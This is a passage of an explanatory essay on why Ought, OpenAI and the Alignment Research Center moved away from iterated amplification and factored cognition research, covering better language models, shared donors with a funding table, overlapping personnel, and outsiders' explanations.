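The project is good evidence that AI agents can divide up a huge amount of checkable work. It is weaker evidence for factored cognition, in which each worker sees very little, because the agents could search a shared library and work on long proofs. Their plan also closely followed Wiles's argument, so people had already done much of the highest-level splitting. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job thought the result showed a great deal about what computer-checked proof can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

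The project also didn't test whether people can supervise work they can't check. Lean checks the proof, so people can trust it without reading 13 million lines, provided that Lean works correctly and the theorem at the top is stated correctly. There is no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether an economic policy is wise or a research plan is safe. A team of agents could divide up those questions too, but a person would have to judge whether the pieces were right and whether together they answered the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists two problems as open: which tasks people can usefully split up, and how to make sure that supervising the pieces achieves the purpose of supervising the whole.

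## What pressures did the three organizations share?

Ought, OpenAI and Christiano all took up new projects between 2020 and 2022, so the changes might share a cause. Language models improved quickly in those years, some of the same donors funded the work, and several people were involved with more than one organization. But better models affected Ought and OpenAI much more than ARC, and neither Ought nor ARC seems to have been short of money when it chose its new work. Because of the overlap in people, the three changes amount to fewer than three independent judgments on amplification.

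### Better language models

In October 2019, Ought said it relied mainly on human participants because AI systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning". It planned for models to eventually take over all of the participants' work, from splitting up questions to judging the answers. GPT-2 was still far from being able to do that. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2020, could pick up many tasks from a few examples in a prompt. This left much less reason to have people play the part of AI systems, and by December Ought was testing a research assistant built on GPT-3.

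GPT-3 can't have ended Ought's experiments, though, because they had stopped months earlier. There is good evidence that it helped turn Elicit from a forecasting tool into a research assistant, since the new features depended on it. It could also explain why Ought never went back to the experiments, but that is a guess. Stuhlmüller did say that Ought could have used models instead of people in 2017 if good enough ones had existed, but he wasn't explaining why the experiments ended.

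GPT-3 pushed OpenAI both toward amplification and away from it. It made possible the book summaries, OpenAI's largest test of anything like amplification. It was also a product that often failed to do what customers asked, and RLHF was a good way to fix that. GPT-3 may also have removed some of the purpose of OpenAI's debates between people, since the 2019 argument for them was that models couldn't yet hold a realistic discussion. Barnes and Christiano did come to prefer theory or experiments with models, but by then they had already found obfuscated arguments, and GPT-4 was still a poor debater three years later.

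ARC had the least reason to care which models existed. When its only researchers were Christiano and Mark Xu, ARC wrote in *ARC is hiring* that it worked almost entirely "with pen and paper". It held methods to Christiano's worst-case standard, so a better model would not have changed the problem. GPT-3 may have made the problem more vivid. Christiano's essay about a model fluent in Klingon came out a few months after GPT-3, but he had been discussing translation as a hard case since about 2016.

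### Money from the same donors

Open Philanthropy supported all three organizations, starting with OpenAI when it was still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes its support for OpenAI, and its *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes its support for Ought. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to fund, supported Ought and ARC. The charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, also supported both. The foundation's Future Fund (2022) announced a grant for Ought's Elicit, and Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) describes the grant to ARC.

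| Date | Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30,000,000 over three years |
| May 2018 | Ought | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 |
| November 2019 | Ought | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years |
| January 2020 | Ought | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 |
| Second half of 2021 | Ought | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $542,000 |
| March 2022 | ARC | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 |
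| By June 2022 | Ought | Future Fund | $5,000,000 |
| 2022 | ARC | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000, later returned |
| Second half of 2022 | ARC | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,179,000 |
| November 2022 | ARC | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years |
| First half of 2023 | Ought | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $358,000 |
| First half of 2023 | ARC's evaluation team | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,247,000 |

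Running out of money was not the reason Ought stopped its experiments. In February 2020, weeks after its report on movie reviews, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in donations. Open Philanthropy gave $2,593,333 of this through grants in November 2019 and January 2020. Christiano gave $900,000, Tallinn $150,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $100,000, and smaller donors the remaining $40,559. Ought had spent about $1 million a year in 2019, so the donations could cover nearly four years at that rate.

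Donors may also have influenced Ought's move toward a product, though the Future Fund's grant came too late to prompt it. Ought decided to build a research assistant about a year before the Future Fund opened in February 2022. The fund's $5 million for Elicit was more than the whole 2020 round and may have helped Ought continue with that plan.

The donors' descriptions of Ought changed along with its work. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected research on "deliberation and amplification", which would become more "application-driven" over time if the results supported it. In 2020 it said it was supporting research on factored cognition. In 2022 the Future Fund wrote about supervising AI through "process-based systems". In July 2023, Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) described Ought as a "product-driven research lab". It listed $358,000 for Ought, which appears to be the same money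 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed. Donors kept giving under each description, so they were probably following Ought's plans, though they may have asked for changes in private.

ARC chose its first problem before the large grants arrived. According to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022), Open Philanthropy supported ARC in March 2022, nearly a year after Christiano announced the center and some months after the first report on latent knowledge. A center with one or two theorists is cheap to run, and Christiano, who had recently given away $900,000, probably didn't need to pick a topic to please donors.

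Even the loss of the FTX money seems to have made little difference. ARC had spent only a small part of its $1.25 million grant and decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses. Open Philanthropy had also granted ARC $1.25 million in November 2022. Neither organization described that grant as a replacement, but it looks like one, and ARC said that other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

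OpenAI's finances changed far more. Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year came with a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky, who planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage work on alignment. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the entire grant. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky thought that OpenAI would probably have taken these steps earlier without the grant.

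OpenAI's need for revenue probably helps explain why InstructGPT got so much attention, since a company that sells access to its models has a reason to prefer research that improves them soon. That need is a weaker explanation for the decline of amplification. Researchers there already planned to start with RLHF when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and a year after the Microsoft deal the alignment team still put most of its effort into tasks that people couldn't judge unaided. Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" concerned a team that was already working mostly on methods other than amplification.

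### A small circle of people

Christiano proposed amplification, led the OpenAI team that tested it, was Ought's largest individual donor and sat on its board, and then founded ARC. He also advised Open Philanthropy, whose case for its first grant to Ought included the sentence "Paul Christiano is excited by Ought's plan and work, and we trust his judgement." A committee set the amount of the January 2020 grant, so the decision did not rest on his opinion alone. But he and Open Philanthropy together provided 92% of the money in the 2020 round, and Open Philanthropy's confidence in Ought was based partly on his.

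OpenAI and its donor were also closely connected. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2017 grant, it disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

William Saunders connects Ought's experiments to OpenAI's critique models. He joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019 and led its machine learning projects. With Owain Evans, he proposed three projects for researchers interested in iterated amplification: applying it to math problems, applying it to models that learn to carry out programs step by step, and finding ways to decide when a fast distilled model is good enough and when a question needs to be split up, which is slower. By 2022 he was the first author of OpenAI's paper on critiques of summaries.

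Other OpenAI researchers also helped Ought. Jeff Wu helped it fine-tune GPT-2, and Beth Barnes and Long Ouyang regularly commented on its experiments. Wu and Ouyang later led the book-summary project, and Barnes worked on the debates about physics. All three would have known about Ought's difficulties long before outsiders did.

Saunders may well have brought useful experience from Ought to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not necessarily get the idea of judging answers from him. Leike had proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018, before Ought switched to factored evaluation, so OpenAI could have arrived at critique models without Ought.

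The overlap changes how much anyone can learn from seeing three organizations take up other work. Suppose an organization is twice as likely to leave amplification if the method is badly flawed as it is if the method is sound. If three organizations leave independently, the odds that the method is flawed go up by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Someone who started with even odds should then be 89% confident that it is flawed. If all three left because one person changed his mind, the odds only double, and confidence should be 67%. If that person left for an unrelated reason, such as wanting to do theory, confidence should stay at 50%.

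OpenAI's and ARC's moves away from amplification were only partly independent. Christiano left OpenAI and founded ARC as part of one career decision, so counting the two organizations separately counts much of that decision twice. But OpenAI continued the work on book summaries after he left, under a successor who had his own version of the amplification idea.

Ought's change is harder to trace to Christiano. He said that by early 2018 he already thought amplification needed fundamental additions. Yet in 2019 he publicly called Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment" and then gave it $900,000. He evidently thought factored cognition was still worth testing, so his doubts are unlikely to be the reason Ought stopped testing it. As a board member he could have influenced the decision in other ways, but neither he nor Ought has said that he did.

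### How outsiders explained the decline

People outside the three organizations mostly looked for a research result that had discredited amplification. Wentworth thought Ought's experiments had confirmed what anyone could see in a large company, and a reader of OpenAI's debate research wondered whether obfuscated arguments were to blame. In the forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, Chris Leong began with a description of scalable oversight by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The description seemed to him to suggest that people no longer expected amplification to work.

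Ought's factored cognition experiments were inconclusive, and it became inactive almost four years later, after it had sold Elicit to the new company. Leong's explanation that Ought was mostly inactive because these experiments had failed is therefore misleading. Leong also believed that the supposed failure had made many people pessimistic about the factored cognition hypothesis. If it did, part of amplification's poor reputation comes from a failure that Ought never reported.

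Leong's main argument doesn't depend on that history. Ought tried to split problems into pieces that people could finish quickly, but he did not think iterated amplification required this. He is right about the definition, which only requires the person to divide a task into easier ones, and each of those could take a day. A failure with 90-second or ten-minute pieces would therefore not show that longer pieces fail too. The players in Ought's relay might have found the one-line bug if they had each had an afternoon.

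Longer pieces, however, make it slower to collect examples from people. OpenAI's tests on algorithmic problems used at least 6,000 examples per task of how to split a question. People would need 150 hours to supply that many at 90 seconds each, but 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work for one person, if each example took an eight-hour day. Open-ended questions would probably require many more examples.

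A copy of the model that reads and thinks for a whole day is also more exposed to misleading inputs. A tree of people who each work for a day is more like an ordinary company, which makes Wentworth's comparison harder to dismiss. Longer pieces wouldn't remove Christiano's own objection either, because even in a day a person can't absorb the patterns in billions of sentences.

Another explanation is that AI companies found a better way to make models more capable, by training them on problems whose answers a program can check. This may well be why few companies see a need for iterated amplification today, but it can't explain the earlier changes, because developers didn't widely adopt this kind of training until after 2022.

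A more general doubt is whether any amount of delegated thinking can make up for missing evidence. Small errors in today's weather measurements grow until they ruin a forecast for next month, and a larger tree of assistants can't correct them. Collecting more data often takes much less effort than reasoning further from what you have. This limits what HCH could ever do, but an AI trained in any other way would need the same data.
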